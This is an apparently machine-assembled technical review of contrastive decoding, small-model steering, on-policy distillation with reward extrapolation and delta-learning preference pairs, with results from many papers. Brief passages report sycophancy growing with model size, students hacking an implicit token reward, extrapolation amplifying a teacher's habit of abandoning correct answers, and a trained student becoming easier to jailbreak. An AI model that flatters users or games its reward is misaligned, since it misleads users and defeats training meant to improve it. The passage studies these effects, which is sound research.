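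The easiest case is a multiple-choice question, where the models score each option and the highest-scoring one is chosen. O'Brien and Lewis did this with their weighted score, adjusted for the length of each option. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0% with β at 1. Accuracy on the harder half of a school science test rose from 56.1% to 59.7%, but on the easier half it fell from 79.1% to 76.9%. Other tests hardly changed. With β at 0.5, the average of the eight individual scores rose by about one point, although the paper reports a larger gain that does not match those scores. HellaSwag may be an unusually favourable test, because a language model wrote its wrong endings, and penalising text that a small model predicts well could help identify them.

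Free text is harder to score. In *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that larger models in the same family write better, so text should be better if a larger model assigns it a higher probability than a smaller one does. They fine-tuned T5 models of several sizes on dialogues, calculated the log-ratio of the larger and smaller models' probabilities for each token of new dialogues, and compared the results with people's ratings of coherence.

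Averaging the log-ratio over all tokens gave a correlation of 0.31 with the ratings. Taking the single highest log-ratio gave 0.46, which makes sense if a few tokens account for most of the contrast. The best method was a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that converted the sequence of log-ratios into one score. It reached 0.53, and 0.59 when the expert had 11 billion parameters. A language model prompted to act as a judge reached 0.57. The raw log-ratio evidently contained some information about quality, but extracting most of it required labelled data, which the log-ratio was supposed to make unnecessary.

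Lu and colleagues also reversed the subtraction to produce text worse than the amateur's own, and used that text as bad examples to train a different kind of scorer. This scorer's correlation with the ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.31 when the bad examples came directly from the smallest T5 model and 0.09 when they came from a larger one. The larger model's text was presumably too good to serve as a bad example.

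*ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to doubt the plain log-ratio. In its tests on summaries, log-ratios from pairs of Llama models had average correlations of 0.40 to 0.43 with human ratings, while a single Llama model's log-probability reached about 0.46. Pairs of Qwen models did about as well as single ones. One cause is that the log-ratio is the same whether both models give a token a probability of 0.9 or both give it 0.1, although these are very different signs of quality. O'Brien and Lewis's score avoids this by keeping the expert's own log-probability, which may be why it worked better for ranking.

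Wang and colleagues' replacement sums the logarithm of |expert − 0.1 × amateur| over all tokens. With Llama models of 8B and 3B, the correlation rose to 0.50. But this is barely a comparison of two models. Before taking logarithms, token A in the table above scores 0.44 and token B scores 0.295, so A ranks first, as it does with the expert alone.

Because of the absolute value, a high amateur probability also raises the score when the expert's probability is very low. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the best translation of a Chinese question ended in the word "logo", which had a probability of 0.0005 under the expert and 0.066 under the amateur. The formula turned these into 0.006, about 13 times the expert's figure, and the translation moved up to first place. It did so because the amateur favoured the right word, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind contrastive decoding.

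### What these scores reward besides quality

A sum of log-ratios usually grows with the number of tokens. Longer summaries also tended to score higher under Llama 8B alone, with a correlation of 0.34. Wang and colleagues' formula with a 3B amateur model lowered the correlation to 0.20.

**Unpredictability.** Li and colleagues compare the amateur to a less informed listener. By that analogy, the log-ratio is higher for text that tells the listener something new. A correct but obvious answer can therefore score close to zero, while an obscure name might score highly whether or not it is right. In their tests, the average log-ratio per token was 0.21 for repetitive text, 0.62 for human text and 0.59 for text sampled from the model. The score clearly separated repetitive text from the rest, but barely separated human text from the model's.

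Comparing a large model with a small one can also reward other behaviours that grow with model size. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot work for tasks on which larger models do worse, because it assumes that larger models do better. Sycophantic agreement increases with size, at least in Qwen3. A quality score built from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B could well reward answers that give in to the user, most strongly on the prompts where the two models differ most.

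### Steering a large model with a small aligned pair

In contrastive decoding, the expert is both the model that writes and one half of the comparison. These roles can be separate, as in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning*, which applied a small model's post-training gap to a larger base model. That method, emulated fine-tuning, and proxy tuning, a similar one from 2024, both follow this formula:

log(steered) = log(large) + w · [log(small, aligned) − log(small, base)] + constant

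The number w sets the strength, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Proxy tuning adds the difference to a model's raw scores before they become probabilities, but the result is the same after rescaling.

Suppose the large model gives token X a probability of 0.6 and token Y 0.4. Alignment training changed the small model's probabilities for X and Y from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. With w at 1, X gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.4/0.7 = 0.34 and Y gets 0.4 × 0.6/0.3 = 0.80, which rescale to 0.30 and 0.70. Y is now the more likely token, although the large model itself has had no alignment training. With w at 2, Y's probability would be 0.89.

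*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the small pair to guide a search instead. The large model generates several short continuations, and the small pair scores each partial answer by its log-ratio. The search extends promising answers and explores more widely where the large model's next token is uncertain. At the end, the small pair ranks the complete answers, and the search returns the highest-ranked one. Because the pair scores text rather than entries in the large model's vocabulary, a pair of GPT-2 models can guide Llama or Qwen.

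One experiment steered Llama3-8B towards positive film reviews by comparing GPT-2 before and after DPO. This raised the score from a sentiment classifier from 2.25 to 4.78, close to the 4.82 from training Llama3-8B directly with DPO. On summaries, steering raised a reward model's score from 1.57 to 2.19, compared with 1.89 for a simpler search using the same pair of small models. The aligned GPT-2 model's own summaries scored only 0.12.

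These results probably overstate the method's benefits somewhat. Ding and colleagues report the best of several search settings, and the reward model for summaries agreed with human preferences only 72% of the time. Even a tiny model can recognise positive sentiment. The search also makes generation considerably slower, since the large model writes many continuations that are not used in the final answer.

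### Why a small pair's preferences might carry over

Ding and colleagues justify the method with two assumptions about how the small models relate to the large one. For any answer y to a given prompt, and with the same positive number k in both lines:

small aligned(y) = c₁ · [large aligned(y)]^k

small base(y) = c₂ · [large base(y)]^k

"Large aligned" is the model that ideal alignment training would produce from the large one. Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives

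small pair's log-ratio = k · (large pair's log-ratio) + constant

The log-ratio on the right is, up to scale, the implicit reward that ideal training of the large model would have optimized. Since k is positive, the small pair ranks all answers in the correct order.

Neither assumption can hold exactly for a pair worth using. Raising probabilities to a positive power does not change their order, so the small and large base models would have the same most probable answer to every question. The large model's only advantage would be a different degree of confidence. But the argument does not need the assumptions to hold exactly, because only the difference between the two small models' errors matters. If the small base model gives some answer a tenth of the probability that the assumption implies, and the small aligned model does the same, the error cancels in the ratio.

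Ding and colleagues write this remaining error as a term Δ added to k times the true reward. The better of two answers still ranks higher if k times its lead in true reward is larger than the other answer's advantage in Δ. The small model can therefore be much less capable than the large one, provided alignment training would have changed both models' preferences in the same way. A developer can test this fairly directly by having people rank some of the large model's answers and checking how often the small pair's log-ratio gives the same order.

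### The same method in image models

Steering with a small pair also works for image generators. A flow model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and a network calculates the direction of each step. In *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), Xie, Zhang and Gong subtract a small base model's direction from that of its aligned version, multiply the difference by a strength w, and add the result to a large model's direction. Their method, AlignGraft, needs three networks at each step instead of one, but no search and no reward model.

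The main test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 2.5 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The pair steered the 8-billion-parameter Large version, which had not been through that training. On GenEval, which checks whether an image shows the requested objects, colours and positions, steering raised the large model's overall score from 0.68 to 0.90 and its score for positioning objects from 0.28 to 0.91. The small aligned model scored higher overall, at 0.93, but the steered large model surpassed it on several measures of human preference.

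Xie and colleagues point out that the combined distribution can be read in two ways:

large base × (small aligned / small base) = small aligned × (large base / small base)

The left side steers the large model with a post-training gap, while the right side steers the small aligned model with a size gap. Both sides describe the same output, so the steered model gets whatever the size gap contains along with the intended alignment.

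### When steering goes wrong

**The two models may barely differ.** The log-ratio then contains little true signal, and its error term can easily determine how texts are ranked. Ding and colleagues tested two small pairs on general instructions. Instruction tuning raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on one reward model by 1.46 points, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's by only 0.23. Guidance from the Llama pair improved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.43 points, while guidance from the Qwen pair improved it by 0.10. When the Qwen pair guided Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already much better than either small model, its score fell from 1.45 to 1.14.

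**The small models can't judge the answer.** Xie and colleagues note that the small pair's signal is valid only for images that both the small and large models could plausibly produce. The same problem arises in text when a small model would almost never write the answer, such as a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Alignment training can teach a small model to prefer a polite tone or a clear layout, but not to prefer a valid proof over an invalid one if it can't tell them apart. The error is therefore largest on hard questions, where a strong model most needs guidance. Razin and colleagues found that log-ratios also depend heavily on exact wording. A good answer may therefore score badly if the large model phrases it in an unfamiliar way.

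**Steering too strongly can make results worse.** When Xie and colleagues raised w, most scores improved up to a point and then declined, with preference and composition scores peaking at w between 2 and 4. A higher w multiplies the small pair's errors along with its useful signal. A wider search has a similar problem, because the highest-scoring of many candidates is likely to be one whose error raises its score. Ding and colleagues found that results were best with a moderate number of candidates at each step and got worse with more.

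AlignGraft requires all three models to share the same internal image format, text encoders and process for adding noise, much as token-by-token steering needs a shared vocabulary. The models don't have to come from the same line of training. A pair built from FLUX.1-dev also improved FLUX.1-Krea, a separately post-trained model of the same size, and recovered 70% of the original gain on one preference score.

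## Training on the log-ratio: sampled text and token rewards

Contrastive decoding and steering run two or three models for every answer. Training a student on the log-ratio requires the extra models only during training. Some developers generate text by contrastive decoding and train the student to imitate it. Others let the student write its own text and use the log-ratio as a reward for each token. Some students trained with token rewards have outperformed their own teachers, though usually by a small margin, and the training easily becomes unstable.

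### Pretraining on text from a good and a bad model

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment small enough to repeat with ten random seeds. Its models had about 100 million parameters and were trained on about 100 million words of books, simple encyclopedia articles, film subtitles and children's stories. The good model was the best checkpoint, and the bad model was a checkpoint from early in training (step 500 of 8,000). The researchers used the openings of about 30,000 held-out passages as prompts and generated 100 million tokens by contrastive decoding and another 100 million by sampling from the good model alone. They trained new models from scratch on a mixture of 70% original and 30% synthetic text.

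| Training text | Average change over seven tests | Perplexity | Grammar (%) | Tracking objects in a story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | – | 24.46 | 71.0 | 27.8 |
| With ordinary samples | +2.96% | 23.56 | 72.1 | 28.1 |
| With ordinary samples, plausibility mask only | +0.66% | 24.33 | 71.7 | 25.5 |
| With contrastive samples | +4.90% | 23.73 | 71.7 | 30.4 |

Both kinds of synthetic text helped. Contrastive text gave the larger average gain and did best on tracking objects, while ordinary samples did more to improve grammar and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Applying the mask without the subtraction helped very little, so the benefit of contrastive text came from the subtraction.

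The comparison somewhat favours contrast, because the researchers tried about a dozen bad models and the main reported figure comes from the best of them. The average gain was 3.55% when the bad model was 20 times smaller than the good one, and 3.29% when it was the good model with parts of its attention randomly switched off. Neither is far above the 2.96% gain from ordinary sampling. An early checkpoint seems the obvious bad model to try first, and it needs no extra training.

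### Instruction data from a model and its own base

CoDIT, Ichinose and colleagues' method of contrasting a post-trained teacher with its own base model, uses contrastive text at a later stage of training, to teach base models to follow instructions. Three teachers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-3-27B) each answered 250,333 requests from real chat logs, and three base models of 4B to 8B parameters trained on the answers. The table averages the results over all nine teacher-student pairs. Another language model chose the best of five ordinary answers.

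| Test | Ordinary answers | Best of five | Contrastive answers | Combinations where contrast did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 45.3 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 8 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 56.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 9 of 9 |
| The same, corrected for length (%) | 42.1 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 8 of 9 |
| MT-Bench score | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 4 of 9 |

GPT-4 models judged all of these tests. MT-Bench has only 80 dialogues, so its weaker result may be noise. On AlpacaEval, the gain over ordinary answers shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.4 after the correction for length, which suggests that the students learned, in part, to write more.

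Oddly, the contrastive answers were no better than the ordinary ones when a language model graded them directly. They made better training data without being better answers. Ichinose and colleagues explain this through the chat vector, which is the difference between the teacher's weights after and before post-training. If that difference is small, a token's log-ratio is approximately

chat vector · gradient of the token's log-probability

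The gradient is the direction the weights would have to move to make the token more likely. Training on tokens with a high log-ratio should therefore move a model's weights in the direction post-training took. To test this, Ichinose and colleagues retrained Olmo 3's base model on each kind of answer and compared the change in its weights with the chat vector. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.149 with contrastive answers and 0.132 with ordinary ones. Contrastive answers gave the higher similarity, as expected, but most of the change in weights pointed elsewhere in both cases, so the chat vector is at best a partial explanation.

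### A small aligned pair teaching a larger model

The pair can also be smaller than the student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* introduced a method called ConG, which has four steps:

1. Align a 3B model with DPO. The preference pairs come from a reward model that ranks five of the 3B model's own answers to each prompt.
2. Generate new answers by contrasting the aligned 3B model with its earlier version.
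3. Fine-tune a 7B or 8B model on those answers with SFT.
4. Have the larger model answer the same prompts, then run DPO with the contrastive answer as chosen and the larger model's own answer as rejected.

By the last step the larger model already writes in the style of the contrastive answers, so the pairs should differ mainly in quality. These are the average win rates over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

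| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its original post-training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the aligned small model's ordinary answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| WeakTeacher, the best rival method | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| SFT on contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| SFT on contrastive answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Switching from ordinary to contrastive answers raised the scores by 12.1 and 9.5 points, and DPO added about 5 more. GPT-4 was the judge, but GPT-5 ranked the methods in the same order. The gains held when the small pair and the student came from different model families. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point after the full procedure.

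As with CoDIT, some of the gain probably comes from length. The Qwen student's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 21.7 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 10.7. The method also still needs a reward model to align the small model, and any bias in that reward model can reach the larger student through the text.

ConG's score for each token includes a setting for the amount of contrast:

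log(aligned) − (1 − α) · log(original)

At α = 1 there is no contrast, and at α = 0 the score is the full log-ratio. This α is unrelated to the threshold in the plausibility mask. Students learned most with α between 0.3 and 0.5, which means subtracting 50 to 70 percent of the original model's log-probability. Stronger contrast kept raising the implicit reward of the generated text, but scores from an independent reward model did not rise steadily with it. Below 0.3, more contrast seems to increase the log-ratio without improving the training data. The paper's discussion sometimes wrongly describes a large α as too much contrast, so the formula is the better guide for anyone copying the setting.

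### Distillation as reinforcement learning

Training on sampled text teaches the student to imitate answers that it might never have written itself. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write and the teacher score. Its usual reward, log(teacher/student), equals log(teacher/reference) − log(student/reference). Averaged over the student's own answers, the second term is a KL divergence, so Yang and colleagues can write the objective as

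maximise: average of log(teacher / reference) − KL(student ‖ reference)

This is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with β equal to 1 and log(teacher/reference) as the reward. In practice, the main difference is that the student gets a reward at every token, whereas RL on mathematics usually gives one reward for the final answer. Common implementations credit each token only with its own log-ratio and ignore its effect on later tokens.

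The weight that Yang and colleagues put on this reward, λ, plays the role of 1/β. The closed-form solution from preference training still applies, so the ideal student p* is the reference multiplied by (teacher/reference) to the power λ, then rescaled. In logarithms,

log p* = λ log(teacher) + (1 − λ) log(reference) − log Z

The target is the reference model at λ = 0 and the teacher at λ = 1. When λ is above 1, the target lies beyond the teacher, which is why this is called reward extrapolation.

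Suppose only two answers are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives each 0.5. With λ = 1.25, the first answer's weight is 0.6^1.25 × 0.5^−0.25 = 0.628 and the second's is 0.4^1.25 × 0.5^−0.25 = 0.378. Dividing by their sum, Z = 1.006, gives target probabilities of 0.624 and 0.376. Training raised the teacher's probability for the first answer from 0.5 to 0.6, and the target raises it slightly more. With λ = 2, the target would be 0.69.

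Going past the teacher only helps if the teacher was moving in a good direction and stopped too soon. Yang and colleagues tested this by having their two RL-trained copies of Qwen3-4B teach the original model. With λ at 1.25, the student averaged 48.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 46.0% for its teacher and 46.5% for ordinary distillation. On code it scored 62.1%, compared with 61.2% for its teacher and 60.8% for ordinary distillation. Another 100 steps of RL raised the mathematics teacher's score by only 0.9 points, so unfinished training doesn't seem to fully explain the student's gain. A single student trained with both teachers also beat each one in that teacher's subject, by 1.7 and 0.8 points.

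### Why a uniform boost magnifies extreme ratios

Training worked with λ = 1.25, but λ = 1.5 could destabilise it. The target multiplies each teacher probability by (teacher/reference) to the power λ − 1. At λ = 1.25, a ratio of 1.2 gives a factor of 1.05, and a ratio of 10,000 gives a factor of 10.

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a thousand under the teacher and one in ten million under the reference, while the two models assign nearly the same probabilities to every other token. The target then gives this token a probability of 1% at λ = 1.25, 9% at λ = 1.5, and 91% at λ = 2.

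The teacher may have learned something real about that token, but a ratio of two tiny probabilities is unreliable, as with "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding removes such tokens with its plausibility mask, which a plain token reward lacks. Yang and colleagues describe the failure as the student hacking the implicit reward by favoring tokens whose log-ratios are large only because of bias.

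Sampling also makes the update noisy, because the student draws one token at each position and learns from that token's reward. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* shows that the extra reward contributes noise in proportion to (λ − 1)², even after the student matches its teacher. In its measurements, the variance of the training signal rose 12.6-fold between λ = 1 and λ = 2.

### Keeping the extremes in check

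Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, keep ordinary distillation as it is and weaken only the extra reward, separately for each token:

reward = log(teacher / student) + γ · q · log(teacher / reference)

The weight q is close to 1 where student and teacher give the sampled token nearly the same probability, and it falls quickly as they diverge. If x is log(teacher/student), then

q = exp( −(e^x − x − 1) / 0.007 )

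A 10% difference between the two probabilities roughly halves q, and when they differ by a factor of 1.65, the extra reward is almost zero. The student therefore imitates the teacher on a token until its probability is close to the teacher's, and only then goes beyond the teacher. The other factor, γ, is a budget between 0 and 1 that adapts to each batch.

Removing the token weight q lowered the mathematics score from 47.7% to 43.4%, while replacing the adaptive budget with a fixed γ of 0.25 made no difference. So nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the token weight, and the adaptive budget mostly removes the need to search for the right constant. Across four tests, REOPD scored between 0.15 points below and 0.42 points above the best fixed λ for each. It does not catch errors that the student and teacher share, because their agreement gives those errors the full extra reward.

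Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D2-OPD*, instead limit how far the target can move from the teacher. At each position they cap the KL divergence between the two at a fixed number ε. If the teacher gives a set of tokens a total probability ρ, the target can give that set at most

(ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

With ε at 1, the token with a teacher probability of 0.001 can never get more than 25% of the target's probability, however large its log-ratio. The cap isn't especially strict, since the target can still assign all its probability to a token with a teacher probability of 0.37.

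Fang and colleagues also change the direction of extrapolation, by mixing the teacher's shift from its base model with the teacher's gap to the initial student. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, the student averaged 47.2% on three mathematics tests. Using only the teacher's shift gave 44.3%, and using only the gap to the student gave 45.1%. The score was 43.3% without the cap and 34.2% without any extrapolation. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Fang and colleagues used an ε of 4 in one of the three settings, so the cap, like λ, needs tuning.

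RIDE, the method in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes for each token, instead of probabilities. It runs the teacher and the teacher's pre-RL checkpoint on the same text and subtracts the checkpoint's hidden states from the teacher's. It then adds a quarter of that difference to the teacher's hidden states and trains the student to reproduce the result. This avoids the huge ratios that tiny probabilities can produce and the noise that a sampled reward adds at a given position. But the student has to start from the teacher's pre-RL checkpoint, so RIDE can't transfer anything between models of different sizes.

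A control experiment with a 1.5B model suggests that the direction matters. Matching the teacher's hidden states gave 54.5%, moving past them in a random direction gave 55.0%, and moving past them in the direction of RL gave 56.4%.

### Do students overtake their teachers?

The table compares results from 2026, in percent. "Fixed λ" means that every token gets the same extrapolation, and the last column gives each study's own alternative.

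| Study and subject | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Fixed λ | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics, same size | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, code, same size | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics, same size | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 47.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, code, same size | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| *The Teacher Is a Direction*, mathematics, 1.5B | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
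| *The Teacher Is a Direction*, mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Fang and colleagues, mathematics, 8B to 4B | 77.8 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| Fang and colleagues, mathematics, 30B to 8B | 78.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 |

Students of the same size as their teachers can outscore them by at most two points. RIDE's students outscored their teachers in all four model pairs it tested, by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but three of those margins are within the variation between random seeds.

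Results with a fixed λ vary across studies. It beat the teacher in both subjects Yang and colleagues tested, but only in mathematics when Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison. In the RIDE study, it scored 5 to 17 points below the teacher on all four pairs. Three of those teachers had gained only 3 to 6 points from RL, which left much less to extrapolate than the 30.6-point gain in Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Training length may also matter, since the λ = 1.25 run on the 1.5B pair peaked within 150 steps and then declined, whereas Sun and colleagues stopped after 50. But ordinary distillation from sampled tokens also left three of the four RIDE students worse than they started, so extrapolation can't be the only cause of the poor results in that study.

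When the teacher is much larger, extrapolation usually leaves most of the gap. Fang and colleagues' student models finished 12 to 32 points behind their teachers. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* reports an exception, an 8B student whose average score on six mathematics tests exceeded its 30B teacher's. The method takes the size of each update from the student's own log-ratio to its base model, and uses the teacher only to decide which updates to keep. The student thus builds on what it learned in its own post-training, which may be why the teacher's score limited it less.

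### Training a larger student with a small model's shift

In these experiments the student is no larger than its teacher. Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues, also works in the other direction. Fang and colleagues write its target as

log p* = log(initial student) + (1/α) · [log(teacher after training) − log(teacher before training)] − log Z

Here α is the strength of the penalty that keeps the student near its starting point. The formula has the same form as emulated fine-tuning, with the student as the large model and 1/α as the steering strength. Direct-OPD in effect trains the result of steering into the student's weights, so the small pair isn't needed after training.

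The teacher can be weaker than the student because the target keeps the student's own probabilities and takes only a change from the teacher. That change has to be useful in the student's own answers. Feng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both got gains from pairs of models smaller than the student, which shows that this works, at least in mathematics.

Fang and colleagues also tested Direct-OPD with teachers larger than the student, and it beat ordinary distillation by 4.0 to 6.5 points in all three settings. They point out that α in this formula controls both the direction in which the target departs from the teacher and how far it departs. Lowering α to strengthen the signal may therefore also change the direction.

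### Effects on behaviour

The experiments with token rewards tested mathematical ability and, in two papers, coding. None of these papers tests whether the student became more honest, more sycophantic or more willing to help with something harmful. The studies of contrastive text come closer, since CoDIT and ConG use a judge to rate how well a model follows instructions. ConG also includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but scores on it changed by less than 0.2 points. Ichinose and colleagues did not consider whether the answers were harmful.

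Token rewards reflect differences in style as well as mathematical skill. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* compared a 4B teacher with a 1.7B student on solutions to mathematics problems. The average size of the log-ratio was 3.5 times greater for style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, than for mathematical tokens, so the student got stronger corrections per token on phrasing and layout. Mathematical tokens still contributed more to the total because they were about eight times as common.

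Extrapolation can also exaggerate a bad habit that the teacher picked up in training, as *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* acknowledges. Suppose preference training raised a teacher's probability of giving up a correct answer on one prompt from 12% to 32%, the average rates for OLMo-3-7B. If the teacher can only keep the answer or give it up, a λ of 1.25 with the earlier checkpoint as the reference would set the student's target at 39%. A developer can look for such a shift before training the student by measuring the behaviour in both the teacher and the reference.

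## Building preference pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Delta learning builds preference pairs by having a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompts and treating the larger model's answers as chosen. This requires neither token probabilities nor a judge. DPO then trains the student on the pairs.

### The recipe

For their best run, Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the next smaller model in its family, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answer 264,806 prompts from Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training. They then ran DPO for one pass over the pairs of answers, trying several learning rates, values of β and amounts of data.

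One of the prompts asks how many of 30 cupcakes are left after everyone in a class of 24 pupils and two adults gets one. The 3B model counted 26 people and answered 4. The 1.5B model left out the adults and answered 6. In other pairs the larger model gave more detail, or worked through a problem where the smaller one gave only an answer. The smaller model sometimes does better, so some pairs mark the worse response as preferred.

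Tülu 3's preference data came from a pool of 22 models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored their answers. Using two small models instead cut the computation for generating answers to about 6% of the original.

Geng and colleagues used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens, so that long answers don't get larger implicit rewards just for being long. Because this division shrinks the log-ratio, they set β to 5 or 10 instead of the usual 0.1. For a 500-token answer, a β of 5 multiplies the total log-ratio by 0.01.

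### Can a student learn from answers worse than its own?

The delta learning hypothesis is that a student model can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even if it could already write a better answer than either. Geng and colleagues first tested this with a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. The researchers then trained copies of the model on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

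| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, labels reversed | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, no difference | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two made it write far more than three. In the two controls, the number of headings fell when the labels were reversed and hardly changed when both answers had three, so DPO doesn't add headings by itself.

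Training on these pairs can also overshoot. At 81 headings, the model was putting nearly every word in bold, since the pairs indicated which direction to move in but not how far. SFT on nine headings overshot too, so the exact numbers probably matter less than the directions.

The next experiment used general quality instead of a single feature. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the model could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence by itself, but the reversed control makes it somewhat more convincing.

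A pilot study had found the same pattern when a GPT-4 judge labeled answers from older models, all weaker than the student. SFT on the chosen answers cut the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Matching data built with GPT-4o

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the checkpoint that Tülu 3's developers used for their own preference training. The table shows averages over eleven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction-following.

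| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's data, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The last two results are best read as a tie. Geng and colleagues took the best of five random seeds for their top setup, following Tülu 3's practice. The 0.4-point lead also comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where the student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without that benchmark, both datasets raised the average by about 4.3 points. A tie is still striking, because no one judged the pairs and the models that wrote them had only 3B and 1.5B parameters.

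However, Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote chosen answers, scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the student's 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 may be partly due to seeing better solutions. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gives cleaner evidence. The student started at 76.0 and rose to 79.8 after training on pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 66.2. The Llama pair raised the student to 81.5, although Llama 3B scored only 75.7. In contrast, Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild* that SFT on the Llama 3B answers lowered the student's score to 70.3, and SFT on the 1B answers lowered it to 46.4.

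The method also worked with another student and another training algorithm. OLMo-2-7B-SFT's score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, compared with 54.8 using its developers' judged data. The Tülu student scored 62.4 when DPO was replaced with SimPO, which needs no reference model. None of the eleven benchmarks measures safety, and the best pair made the student easier to jailbreak.

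### How different, and how good, the answers should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, and trained the Tülu student on each dataset. To measure the difference in quality, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of one to five.

The student's gains grew with the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on this scale, then levelled off. Tülu 3's judged data fell on the same curve. Its gap and that of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs were both past that point, which would explain why the two datasets did equally well even though GPT-4o rated Tülu 3's chosen answers higher (4.44 against 3.98).

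Better chosen answers helped until they came from a model about as good as the student, after which further improvement added little. Pairs with Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers as chosen helped less than the difference between chosen and rejected answers predicted, probably because that model is so much weaker than the student. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen gave a larger gain than SFT on the 72B model's answers. The comparison is a little unfair to SFT, since the student had already been through SFT on good data.

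Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse, even though their answers came from some of the best models. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both answers fell during training. DPO's loss allows this because the difference between the two log-ratios can grow while both fall. Geng and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then discourages good answers. If they are right, a developer with access to a very strong model should pair it with a much weaker one rather than one close to it in strength.

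### Model size as a substitute for a judge

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. For comparison, they cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. GPT-4o's labels led to a higher score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but a lower one on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4o probably favoured long answers, since training on its labels made the student's answers about 200 characters longer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

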